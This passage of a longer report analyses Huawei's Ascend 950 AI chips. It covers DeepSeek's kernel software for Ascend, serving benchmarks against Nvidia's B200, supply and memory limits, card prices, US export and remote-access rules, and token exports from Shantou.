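A kernel has to divide its data into pieces that fit into the chip's small, fast memory. On the Ascend 910B2, the buffer that feeds a vector unit holds about 192 KB, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 32 MB, so the kernel must divide it into at least 171 pieces. A good kernel also loads the next piece while the chip works on the current one. If loading and computing each take a microsecond per piece, the overlap cuts the total time from 342 microseconds to 172.

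The best way to divide and time the work differs from chip to chip. Ascend has separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for simpler vector operations, and each can run its own code. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, alternates between the two kinds of arithmetic, so the programmer has to keep both kinds of core busy. An Ascend chip cannot execute the instructions in a CUDA kernel that are written for Nvidia's matrix units.

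Even two versions of the Ascend 950 may need different settings. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores. Increasing the number of parallel tasks from 56 to 64 raised the measured time from 182 to 391 nanoseconds, apparently because the last eight tasks had to wait for a second round. A chip with 32 matrix cores and 64 vector cores should be able to run all 64 at once.

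If nobody has written a kernel for an operation, the program has to build the operation from general-purpose steps, which can be much slower. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, AMD's MI355X chip at first ran it at only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had raised the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing general PyTorch code with purpose-written kernels, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*.

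An experienced engineer can spend weeks tuning one kernel by hand. In a language such as TileLang, the programmer decides how to divide the data and where to put each piece, and a compiler works out the detailed instructions. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that a matrix multiplication takes more than 500 lines in CUDA and just over 30 in TileLang. The compiler has a separate part for each family of chips, and the part for Ascend produces code in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language.

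OpenAI's Triton saves similar work, but 雷峰网 considers it poorly suited to chips other than Nvidia's. There is a version for Huawei's chips, Triton-Ascend, but the ready-made installation images in its quick-start guide are for machines with 910-series chips, so a customer with a 950 should check for support first.

### DeepSeek's components for Ascend

DeepSeek had already published tools for Nvidia's chips, and each component in the September release corresponds to one of them.

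| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Turns short, Python-like programs into kernels |
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Multiplies matrices, which is most of a model's arithmetic |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Sends data between chips, for example to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model |
| FlashMLA | Computes sparse attention, in which each token looks at only selected parts of a long text |
| TileKernels | Handles simpler vector calculations and data movement |
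| DeepSelect | Quickly filters out the data that later steps need |

A team at Peking University started TileLang, and DeepSeek developed it for heavy use. According to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek says it wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang and that each now has a fast counterpart on Ascend. The word "counterpart" suggests that somebody still had to adapt the kernels to the new chip.

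DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the interface of the Nvidia version, so programs can call it in the same way. TileKernels has a single Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips. 金角财经 (2026) cautions in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* that customers still can't move a whole model to Ascend with one click, because engineers have to tune it and check that it runs reliably.

In September DeepSeek claimed only that several components came close to the hardware's limits in important tests, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026). Precise figures for FlashMLA followed in November. FlashMLA reached 425 trillion operations per second in prefill (98.5% of the hardware limit) and 372 trillion in decode (86.1%), according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). Both percentages imply a limit of about 432 trillion, which matches the 16-bit speed of a 950 with 28 matrix cores. FlashMLA therefore appears to do its main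 arithmetic in 16-bit format, in which the 950 is slower than the 910C.

On Nvidia's B200, FlashMLA reaches 1,350 trillion operations per second in prefill and 1,024 trillion in decode, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. That makes the B200 about three times as fast as the Ascend chip, although its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is more than five times as high. DeepSeek's engineers have evidently made very thorough use of the Ascend chip, so better software can make this kernel only slightly faster, at least in prefill.

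赵 also reports that DeepEP-Ascend uses 90 to 95% of the links' physical bandwidth with 8 to 32 cards. A 1,024-card cluster may use a smaller share, because bandwidth per die on CloudMatrix384 fell as the experts spread over more dies.

### The 950 in live service

On 1 December 2026, a day after the overseas launch, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s already handle substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The code is part of DeepInfer, a serving framework that DeepSeek first released on 20 October for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

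DeepSeek also disclosed figures from two hours of operation on 950DT chips. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds and 90% within 459, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

The wait is short largely because of caching. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the prompt tokens in earlier requests and stored the results, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each card processes 26,030 new tokens per second, so an entirely new prompt of that length would take 3.8 seconds of one card's time. With the cache, only about 2,760 tokens are new, and they take 0.11 seconds. Caching greatly helps a coding agent that keeps resending a long conversation, but a law firm that has a model read each contract once would wait much longer or need many more cards.

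DeepSeek claims world-class latency and economy for this system, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). Whether it is economical depends on the price of the card. By DeepSeek's own revenue figures, each 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices and 80% load, compared with 318.1 yuan for a competing chip that DeepSeek doesn't name. 赵 thinks that chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer requires that generation of Nvidia chip. The 950DT is the cheaper choice for this job only if it costs less than 37% as much per hour as the competing chip.

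DeepSeek also published charts of how both chips perform under different loads. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* gives figures read off these charts by eye. In the decode test, 64 cards shared the experts and each conversation was about 130,000 tokens long. The speeds per user in the table are each card's output divided by its number of users.

| Users per card | 950DT, tokens/s per card | B200, tokens/s per card | 950DT as share of B200 | 950DT, tokens/s per user | B200, tokens/s per user |
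|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

With only eight users, neither chip is fully used, so the faster one has little advantage. 钛媒体 rightly dismisses the 93% figure as irrelevant to a commercial service, where so few users per card would be very expensive. It estimates from the speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek's live service has about 64 users per card, which would put the 950DT at 47% of the B200.

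Even 47% overstates the 950DT's output relative to the B200's, because the two chips do not give each user the same speed. A 950DT serving 64 users produces 131 tokens per second for each, while a B200 serving 128 users produces 186 for each. At a target of about 130 tokens per second per user, a B200 therefore produces at least 2.8 times as much as a 950DT, which puts the 950DT at 35% or less. At the top of the table, a B200 with 16 users is slightly faster for each of them than a 950DT with eight, so the 950DT produces at most 48% as much. For a service with a fixed target speed, one B200 produces roughly as much as three 950DTs, which is consistent with DeepSeek's revenue figures.

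In prefill, the 950DT processes about 37% as many tokens as the B200 at every load tested. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives slightly lower overall figures, 33% for prefill and 42% for decode. These are good results for a chip with 18% of the B200's peak FP8 speed and half its memory bandwidth. 钛媒体 attributes them partly to DeepSeek's software and partly to this job leaving some of the B200's arithmetic capacity unused.

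AICS customers may get different results. DeepSeek calls its machine type "950DT-PC16 UBL128", probably the 128-card supernode it developed with Huawei, while TechNode linked AICS to a 1,024-card cluster. The published code is also up to 5% slower than the version DeepSeek uses, according to 钛媒体.

### Results on the older 910 chips, and on training

In the best serving test of the 910 series so far, by Zuo and colleagues, the 910C ran DeepSeek-R1 at about 90% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 per chip. The 950DT's much lower result is not directly comparable, because it was measured against the B200, which is two years newer than the H100, and with a different model and software.

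The published training figures come from Huawei's own Pangu models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips and used more than 50% of their peak arithmetic speed. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, it reached 30% on about 6,000 chips. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which is also dense, on up to 16,384 H100s. These percentages show that Huawei's engineers can keep thousands of Ascend chips busy, but not how fast the chips are, because each percentage is relative to the chip's own peak speed.

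There appear to be no comparable figures for a large training run on the 950. Xu told journalists in September that the 950DT had done very well in training tests and that many models would be trained on it from 2027, according to a transcript from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻. DeepSeek knows the chip better than almost any other customer, but it still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips and plans to run mostly inference on the 950DTs it has ordered for its new data centre, 雷峰网 reports.

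### Is the gap with CUDA closing?

HiSilicon's Liao Heng told the same journalists that the gap had narrowed greatly and the two sides were close to parity, or had even reached it. He said software had been a huge obstacle for Ascend two years earlier, because a generation of researchers had grown up with PyTorch and CUDA. Since then, models have become so complex that ordinary PyTorch code no longer runs them efficiently. Leading laboratories now have to write their own large kernels in new languages, and Liao argues that this makes CUDA less important to them.

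Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran DeepSeek's V4 properly on the day it was released. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only CUDA ran them properly on the first day. Shan and Patel now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Nvidia's software has faults too. For more than a week, its TensorRT-LLM program could produce garbled output from V4 Pro without reporting an error, because an engineer had removed a check instead of adding support for the larger model.

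But V4 was close to the best case for Huawei. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek had optimised the model for Ascend before the release. Shan and colleagues describe Huawei's strategy as having kernels and instructions ready whenever a Chinese laboratory releases a new model. A Brazilian company that builds on an American or European model can't rely on the same preparation.

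Liao's argument also applies mainly to laboratories that write their own kernels. A bank with four AI developers depends on software that others have written and tested, which is where CUDA's lead is greatest. In 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an engineer who adapts models to Chinese chips says that the differences between companies add a great deal of work. Model developers therefore tend to prefer chips with established software.

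Moving a training program is harder still. According to 雷峰网, DeepSeek has to replace every call to Nvidia's matrix and communication libraries and then test each of its own kernels on the new chip. A mistake in how the chips combine their results may not crash the program, which can then run for weeks at full speed and produce a useless model.

Documentation is another problem for customers who don't read Chinese. Huawei provides English material for MindIE and Ascend C, but the Triton-Ascend guide with the installation images is in Chinese. Some tools are also quite new. Ascend C's English release notes from May 2026 list a beta version that lets programmers print values from inside certain vector functions, which is a basic way to find bugs.

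### What a foreign customer could move

Serving an open DeepSeek model with few changes is the easiest job to move. The customer can start from code that already handles real traffic, and the chip does best when users keep returning to long, cached conversations. Other popular Chinese models are probably the next easiest, provided vLLM-Ascend or MindIE supports the exact version. Training such a model further on a company's own records should also be manageable if the program uses only standard PyTorch operations. The customer should first run a few hundred training steps on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and check that the errors fall at the same rate.

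A company with its own CUDA kernels needs substantial engineering work to move to Ascend, and whether the savings justify it depends on how many cards the company runs. If the move costs $150,000 in engineers' time and saves 50 cents per card per hour, after allowing for the difference in speed, a company running 64 cards all year saves about $280,000 and recovers the cost in six or seven months. With eight cards, recovering the cost takes more than four years, by which time Huawei plans to have released three newer generations of chips.

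Training a large model from scratch is the riskiest choice, especially if the design is new. The customer would have to write missing kernels and look for silent errors, and nobody seems to have published a full-scale training result for the chip. Services that mostly read new documents are technically easy to move but gain little from caching. For them, the 950DT makes sense only at a little over a third of the B200's price, or where the customer can't get Nvidia's chips at all.

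## Autumn 2026: too few chips for China's own demand

Even if a foreign company's software would run well on the 950DT, Huawei still needs to have chips to spare. On 17 September 2026, Xu told journalists in Shanghai that Ascend supply fell far short of demand in China, and that Huawei therefore did not plan to expand fully overseas. The next day, at the same conference, Zhou announced that Huawei Cloud would open its Ascend 950 service to customers abroad.

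### What Xu said about customers abroad

A journalist had asked whether Huawei would take the 950 supernode abroad, and to which markets. In the transcript 界面新闻 published, Xu replied that a few countries badly needed the chips, and that Huawei had run tests for them and supplied very small amounts. Xu did not name the countries.

Another journalist cited reports that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI system, and asked how Huawei balanced customers at home and abroad. Xu said Chinese customers with an urgent need for computing power come first, and that abroad Huawei supplies only the few who can't buy anything else or who insist on an alternative. He admitted that Ascend still lags behind its competitors, and attributed foreign interest to geopolitics and the wish to have more than one supplier.

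AICS can fit within these limits if it stays small. Epoch AI's production estimate works out to roughly 350,000 950DTs for 2026, so a 1,024-card cluster for foreign customers would take about 0.3% of the year's supply. Renting out chips also commits Huawei to less than selling them, because Huawei Cloud keeps the chips and can offer them to someone else when a contract ends.

Transcripts of the conversation came out in early October, and the remarks resurfaced when the service opened abroad. On 30 November, 快科技's *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026) repeated them in almost the same words and presented them as recent. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), from 3 December, gives the same two reasons for foreign demand. The Register cites an interview on the Chinese site cnstock.com, which is therefore probably the September conversation too. If so, Xu was speaking ten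 weeks before the launch, not contradicting it on the day, and two events in November have probably made the Chinese shortage worse since then.

### In commercial use, or still in testing?

Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, which 金角财经 reported as commercial use "at scale". On the same day, Xu said that 950DT supernodes were still in testing and that volume supply was due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The 950PR was already on sale, but Xu said there were not many of those either.

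At least one large machine seems to have been running by then. According to ServerNews, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of state-owned China Telecom started up a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster in September with room for 1,024 accelerators. A few early machines like this would count as "commercial use", but hardly as use "at scale".

Xu's account deserves more weight, because a company presenting a new product has little reason to understate its progress. In autumn 2026, Huawei was not yet delivering large 950DT clusters in volume, even in China.

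### Why Huawei can't make more

Xu said that Huawei supplies as many chips as it can produce, and urged its suppliers to expand faster. Xu thinks China faces much the same bottlenecks as everyone else, because nobody prepared for such a surge in AI demand. Makers of memory and optical modules can charge high prices because customers have no alternative. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps somewhat later in China.

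One limit is the number of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) that SMIC can process. Huawei needs these wafers for both its Ascend chips and its phones. On 29 September a journalist asked Huawei executive Richard Yu how the company divides its supply. Yu said that China's advanced chip capacity could not keep up with demand, but that Huawei had planned for its phones and could broadly meet their current needs, 金角财经 reports.

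As a rough calculation, suppose again that 70% of phone-sized dies are free of defects, and therefore about 35% of the larger dies in the Ascend 950. A standard 300-millimetre wafer then yields about 320 phone chips, or about 50 good Ascend dies, enough for 25 accelerators. At that rate, making 350,000 950DTs takes 14,000 wafers, which could otherwise have gone into 4.5 million phones. Huawei gets more accelerators from each wafer if it can sell dies with a few faulty cores, but each accelerator still takes up much more of the scarce wafer supply than a phone chip does.

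Yu also said Huawei had largely ended its dependence on American technology. If Huawei could document this for the 950, it would help Ascend customers challenge the BIS presumption of May 2025. But Yu acknowledged that China still makes its advanced chips with the older type of lithography machine, and that the newer type is still in development.

Memory is the other limit. No Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't name a source. The missing source is consistent with Epoch AI's suspicion that some of the HBM is smuggled, but Huawei could also be protecting a Chinese supplier from US sanctions like those it faces itself.

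Cutting the 950DT's memory from 144 GB to 96 GB reduces the number of memory dies in each chip from 48 to 32 (four stacks of eight layers), so Huawei can build three chips from the scarce memory that two would have taken. Shorter stacks also fail less often. If each layer has a 98% chance of being added correctly, about 85% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 78% of twelve-layer ones. Even so, 350,000 of the 96 GB chips need more than 11 million good memory dies.

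Huawei is also designing its own HBM and plans to present a paper on it at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A better design may make memory stacks faster or easier to build, but someone still has to manufacture them.

Huawei's 910C deliveries give a rough idea of how many chips it can supply. Xu said the company had delivered more than 1,000 of the 384-chip supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier. That increase of about 700 machines amounts to around 270,000 chips in twelve months, if every machine was full. But many of the dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, so this pace is weak evidence of how many chips SMIC can make alone.

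Output in 2027 is much harder to estimate. If Huawei makes most of its 350,000 950DTs in the second half of 2026 and keeps up the same monthly rate, it will make about 700,000 chips in 2027, before any expansion. They won't all be 950DTs, because the 960DT is due in the first quarter and will probably need the same SMIC process. Each 960DT would also need three times as much memory as a 96 GB 950DT, since 288 GB is planned. Huawei could easily end up making faster chips in 2027 without making many more of them.

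### What the cards cost

By September the shortage had pushed up prices. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50% more than two months before, depending on the contract. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) takes these figures from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. They imply a July price between 167,000 and 208,000 yuan. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, according to 金角财经, which notes that quotes are not final prices and that Huawei did not comment.

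Other Chinese chipmakers raised prices too. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. That explanation fits the 950PR less well, since Epoch AI suspects its memory is not HBM. But demand for HBM has also made other memory scarce. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries.

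The two versions of the 950 contain the same processor, but the 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR. The difference must partly reflect the memory and the faster links between chips, and partly what customers are willing to pay. The 950PR is far better value for prefill, where the two are about equally fast.

Customers may be willing to pay a lot. By DeepSeek's own figures, a 950DT serving its models earns 117.9 yuan an hour, or 250,000 yuan in about 88 days. DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, buildings, electricity and staff out of that revenue, and it would earn this much only if it could keep the cards busy with long, cached conversations. Still, a company in that position would lose more by waiting three months for a cheaper card than by paying Huawei's new price.

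These prices limit how low a cloud company can set its rental rates. The cards for a 1,024-card cluster cost at least 256 million yuan ($38 million) at the September quote. Huawei Cloud gets them from its parent company, but every card it rents out abroad is one that Huawei could have sold in China.

### DeepSeek and the other buyers

DeepSeek alone could take nearly half of a year's supply. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The timing depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips. At the price quoted in September, they would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, though such a large customer presumably pays less.

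DeepSeek wants the chips for inference, as a first step toward computing capacity on the scale of a gigawatt. Huawei's ratings for the Atlas 950 imply that 160,000 of the chips would draw about 250 megawatts.

Huawei's Horinger data centre is also in Inner Mongolia, but it appears to be a separate project. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger covers 910B and 910C chips owned by Huawei, while DeepSeek is building its own site for 950DTs. The two sites may not be close together, since TechNode gives DeepSeek's location only as Inner Mongolia, which is more than 2,000 kilometres across. They would have similar computing power. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips have about the same peak FP8 speed as 74,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000.

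Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly paid deposits in April 2026 to reserve Huawei's new chips, according to AI钦天监's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). None of them relies on Huawei alone. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had delivered 470,000 accelerators by March, and Tencent accounted for 84% of the 2025 revenue of Enflame, another Chinese chipmaker. According to 金角财经, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its chip shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 this year and gave ByteDance some chips it had meant to keep for itself.

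Smaller laboratories feel the shortage more directly. When Zhipu released its GLM-5 model, demand used up nearly all its computing capacity within a week, and the company had to stop selling its main subscription for programmers until it found more. A company like that would probably rent a spare Ascend cluster at once, so Huawei Cloud would not need a foreign customer to fill it.

### Has Ascend overtaken Nvidia in China?

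Xu told the journalists that Ascend has probably passed Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei can collect. Xu said Nvidia's share is very hard to measure, and gave no percentage or method.

AI钦天监 reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Huawei to take more than 50% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* similarly forecasts that Huawei and Cambricon are likely to be the main winners.

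Nvidia's accounts support the claim, at least for legal sales. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200s sold to China under licence made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they were all H200s, there would be roughly a million of them, with about six times the combined peak FP8 speed of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The figure covers several years and comes from a single firm, but it shows how Huawei could lead in annual sales while Chinese laboratories still did much of their work on Nvidia's chips.

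The shares also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Until November 2026, renting chips abroad was one of the main ways around the shortage.

### November 2026: Nvidia stops shipping and BIS restricts rentals

Nvidia's legal sales to China had only recently resumed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, replaced the default refusal of H200 licences with case-by-case review. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October.

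On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The decision seems to have been Nvidia's, and Betz (2026) also describes it that way in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, although ServerNews counts the H200 among new American bans. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms of national security changing the company's market.

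Whatever the reason, Chinese buyers have to spend that money elsewhere. The gap left by a single quarter is $2.4 billion, which would buy about 64,000 950DTs at Huawei's September quote, or 18% of the estimated output for 2026.

The rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, affects even more computing power. Since 2023 a Chinese-owned company has needed a BIS licence to receive advanced chips even at a subsidiary abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Chinese companies could avoid this requirement by renting, because a data-centre company in Malaysia could buy the chips and let them log in. BIS (2026) issued the new rule to prevent this.

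Chinese companies had come to depend on Southeast Asia for advanced chips. Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 of them there from the American company Oracle for five years, at a cost of about $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report that AI钦天监 cites. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through Southeast Asian suppliers.

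The new licensing threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, so deals of this size are far above it. Splitting a contract among several buildings may not bring it under the threshold, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one. According to Morrison Foerster, operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. They must also identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

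The table compares the Ascend capacity needed to replace the two largest of these deals with other demands on Huawei's supply. Each rented chip is assumed to do the work of three 950DTs, as a B200 does in DeepSeek's serving tests. The type of chip in Tencent's deal is not public.

| Use | 950DTs needed | Share of estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,024-card cluster for foreign customers | 1,024 | 0.3% |
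| Replacing ByteDance's B200s in Malaysia | 108,000 | 31% |
| DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia | 160,000 | 46% |
| The 256,000-card cluster | 262,144 | 75% |
| Replacing Tencent's chips from Oracle | 300,000 | 86% |

Together these come to more than twice the year's output, though some may overlap and none has to be complete in 2026. Replacement would also be expensive. Tencent's deal works out at about $70,000 per chip over five years, presumably including the building and the electricity. Three 950DTs cost at least $112,000 without either.

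Huawei will not get all of this demand. BIS may grant some licences, and its exception for commercial recommendation systems could cover part of ByteDance's work. Chinese companies can also buy from Huawei's domestic rivals or let foreign cloud companies run their models. Moonshot already has such an arrangement with Amazon, and Zhipu has signed several with other providers. The rule applies to computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so lawyers will have to work out whether it covers these arrangements.

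By 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models in China and run them abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up development of Chinese alternatives.

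More training in China would add to demand for the 950DT in particular, because Huawei builds its supernodes mainly for training. The deadline for existing rentals is 17 February 2027, close to when Xu expects volume supply to begin, so Chinese companies that lose their capacity abroad will be looking for chips at about the same time. Xu has promised to serve those companies first.

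## June to November 2026: foreign sales and token exports before the launch

Before Huawei Cloud's overseas launch on 30 November 2026, companies outside China that wanted Ascend computing had to get chips installed in their own country or send their work to machines in China. Huawei had let very few chips go abroad. A cluster of 950DTs for foreign users opened on 13 November in the southern Chinese port city of Shantou.

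### Chips installed abroad

In June, Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, confirmed that Huawei was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips in its cloud and AI services there. Chen gave no timeline and described the Ascend 950 as "still in the early stages" of deployment even in China (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei would presumably keep the chips and rent them out from data centres in the region, as it does in China. This has become harder in Brazil since 19 November, when BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for the country.

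The best evidence of Ascend chips working abroad is Xu's September remark about tests and very small deliveries in a few unnamed countries. Their use in Malaysia is unconfirmed. In a May 2025 speech, a deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks and Huawei denied selling any Ascend chips there.

### The Shantou cluster

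The Shantou cluster cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews, which cited a South China Morning Post report on China's token-export ambitions. In a token export, users abroad send requests to an AI model running in a data centre in China and receive the output, while the chips stay in China.

Three companies share the work on the Shantou cluster, according to IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* (2026). Huawei supplies the computing hardware. The Shantou branch of China Telecom provides the machine rooms and the network, including its submarine cable landing station. Guangdong Tianyima, a listed information-technology company, pays for the project, builds it and runs the business. Foreign customers therefore deal with Tianyima or its sales partners, while AICS customers deal with Huawei Cloud.

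The partners have not said how many chips the cluster will have, but its cost sets an upper limit. At Huawei's September quote of 250,000 yuan per card, the budget of 1 billion yuan would buy 4,000 950DTs, or about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production. The actual number is probably well below that if the budget also covers cooling, storage and network equipment. A cluster of this size barely affects Huawei's supply to Chinese customers.

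The project is large for Tianyima. In September the company announced a joint venture with a registered capital of 10 million yuan to speed up its "token factories", according to 证券时报's *天亿马：拟设立合资公司* (2026). In May it had agreed to raise a subsidiary's capital to 170 million yuan, including 80 million from a provincial investment fund. Even if all this money went into the cluster, it would cover less than a fifth of the cost. The rest presumably comes from loans, leasing or other investors.

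### A fairy tale for a toy in Singapore

Shantou had been exporting tokens for more than six months when the 950DT cluster opened. *Shantou Drives AI Token Export Boom* (2026), an article from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily republished by Alwihda Info, follows one early request. People's Daily's *算力服务加速迈向全球* (2026) dates the request to 18 May, before the cluster opened, so it ran on older hardware.

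A computing centre in Shantou has a zone that serves only users abroad. According to the Guangdong news outlet 南方+ in *“从无到有”到“日均破千亿”* (2026), requests arrive over a dedicated cross-border line, results return by submarine cable, and the zone has no physical connection to China's public internet. In one case, a user in Singapore said "Tell me a fairy tale" to an AI toy, which sent the recording to the zone. Software there recognised the speech in under a second, composed a story and sent it back as audio.

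A China Telecom engineer puts the delay between Shantou and Singapore at 32.7 milliseconds. This is probably the round-trip figure, since light in glass fibre needs 28 milliseconds to travel the roughly 2,800 kilometres between the cities and back. People's Daily also mentions a response within 0.1 seconds, which must mean the first reaction, because recognising the speech alone took up to a second.

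A delay of 33 milliseconds hardly matters for most uses. In DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and a user in Singapore would wait about 310. The tokens then arrive in a steady stream, so the distance adds a delay only once per request. For an AI agent that makes 100 requests one after another, the total would be about three seconds. From São Paulo, 18,300 kilometres away, it would be at least 18 seconds, which is one reason Shantou concentrates on Southeast Asia.

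The user in Singapore listened to five stories, which used about 100,000 tokens. At 2 yuan per million tokens, the bill was 0.2 yuan, or 3 US cents. A written story of 1,000 words has about 1,500 tokens, so most of the 20,000 tokens per story probably represented audio, or instructions that the model processes again with every request.

### How much Shantou exports

Shantou's published figures show very fast growth from almost nothing. The revenue in the table assumes that every customer pays the toy's price of 2 yuan per million tokens.

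| Date in 2026 | Tokens per day | Revenue per day (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| April, actual use | 100 million | 200 |
| 23 September, actual use | 65 billion | 130,000 |
| 24 September, actual use | over 100 billion | over 200,000 |
| November, actual use | 100 billion | 200,000 |
| November, registered demand | over 3 trillion | over 6 million |

*日均650亿Token出海* (吴, 2026) reports that Shantou handled 65 billion tokens a day, and 南方+ later reported more than 100 billion. The lower figure may count only tokens for users abroad, and the higher one all use. Shantou reached 100 billion a day before the 950DT cluster opened, so the new chips did not contribute to that figure. IT之家 warns that the 3 trillion tokens of registered demand are not the same as actual use.

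Even 100 billion tokens gives Shantou a share below 0.1%, since Chinese AI services processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March (Jiang, 2026, *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*). At the rate DeepSeek achieves with 64 users per card, about 140 Ascend 950DT cards could generate all 100 billion tokens. The registered demand would need about 4,100 cards, close to the most that 1 billion yuan could buy. Tianyima seems to have built the cluster for customers who have expressed interest but not yet started using it.

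Some of the "overseas" demand also comes from Chinese companies. People's Daily names, among other users, a Shenzhen toy manufacturer and a Chinese-invested fibre-optic company in Vietnam with a dedicated line to Shantou. 南方+ mentions services that produce advertising videos and customer-service bots for Chinese online exporters. These are real exports if the end users live abroad, but they provide little evidence about whether a bank in Jakarta would send its data to China.

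### Is it profitable?

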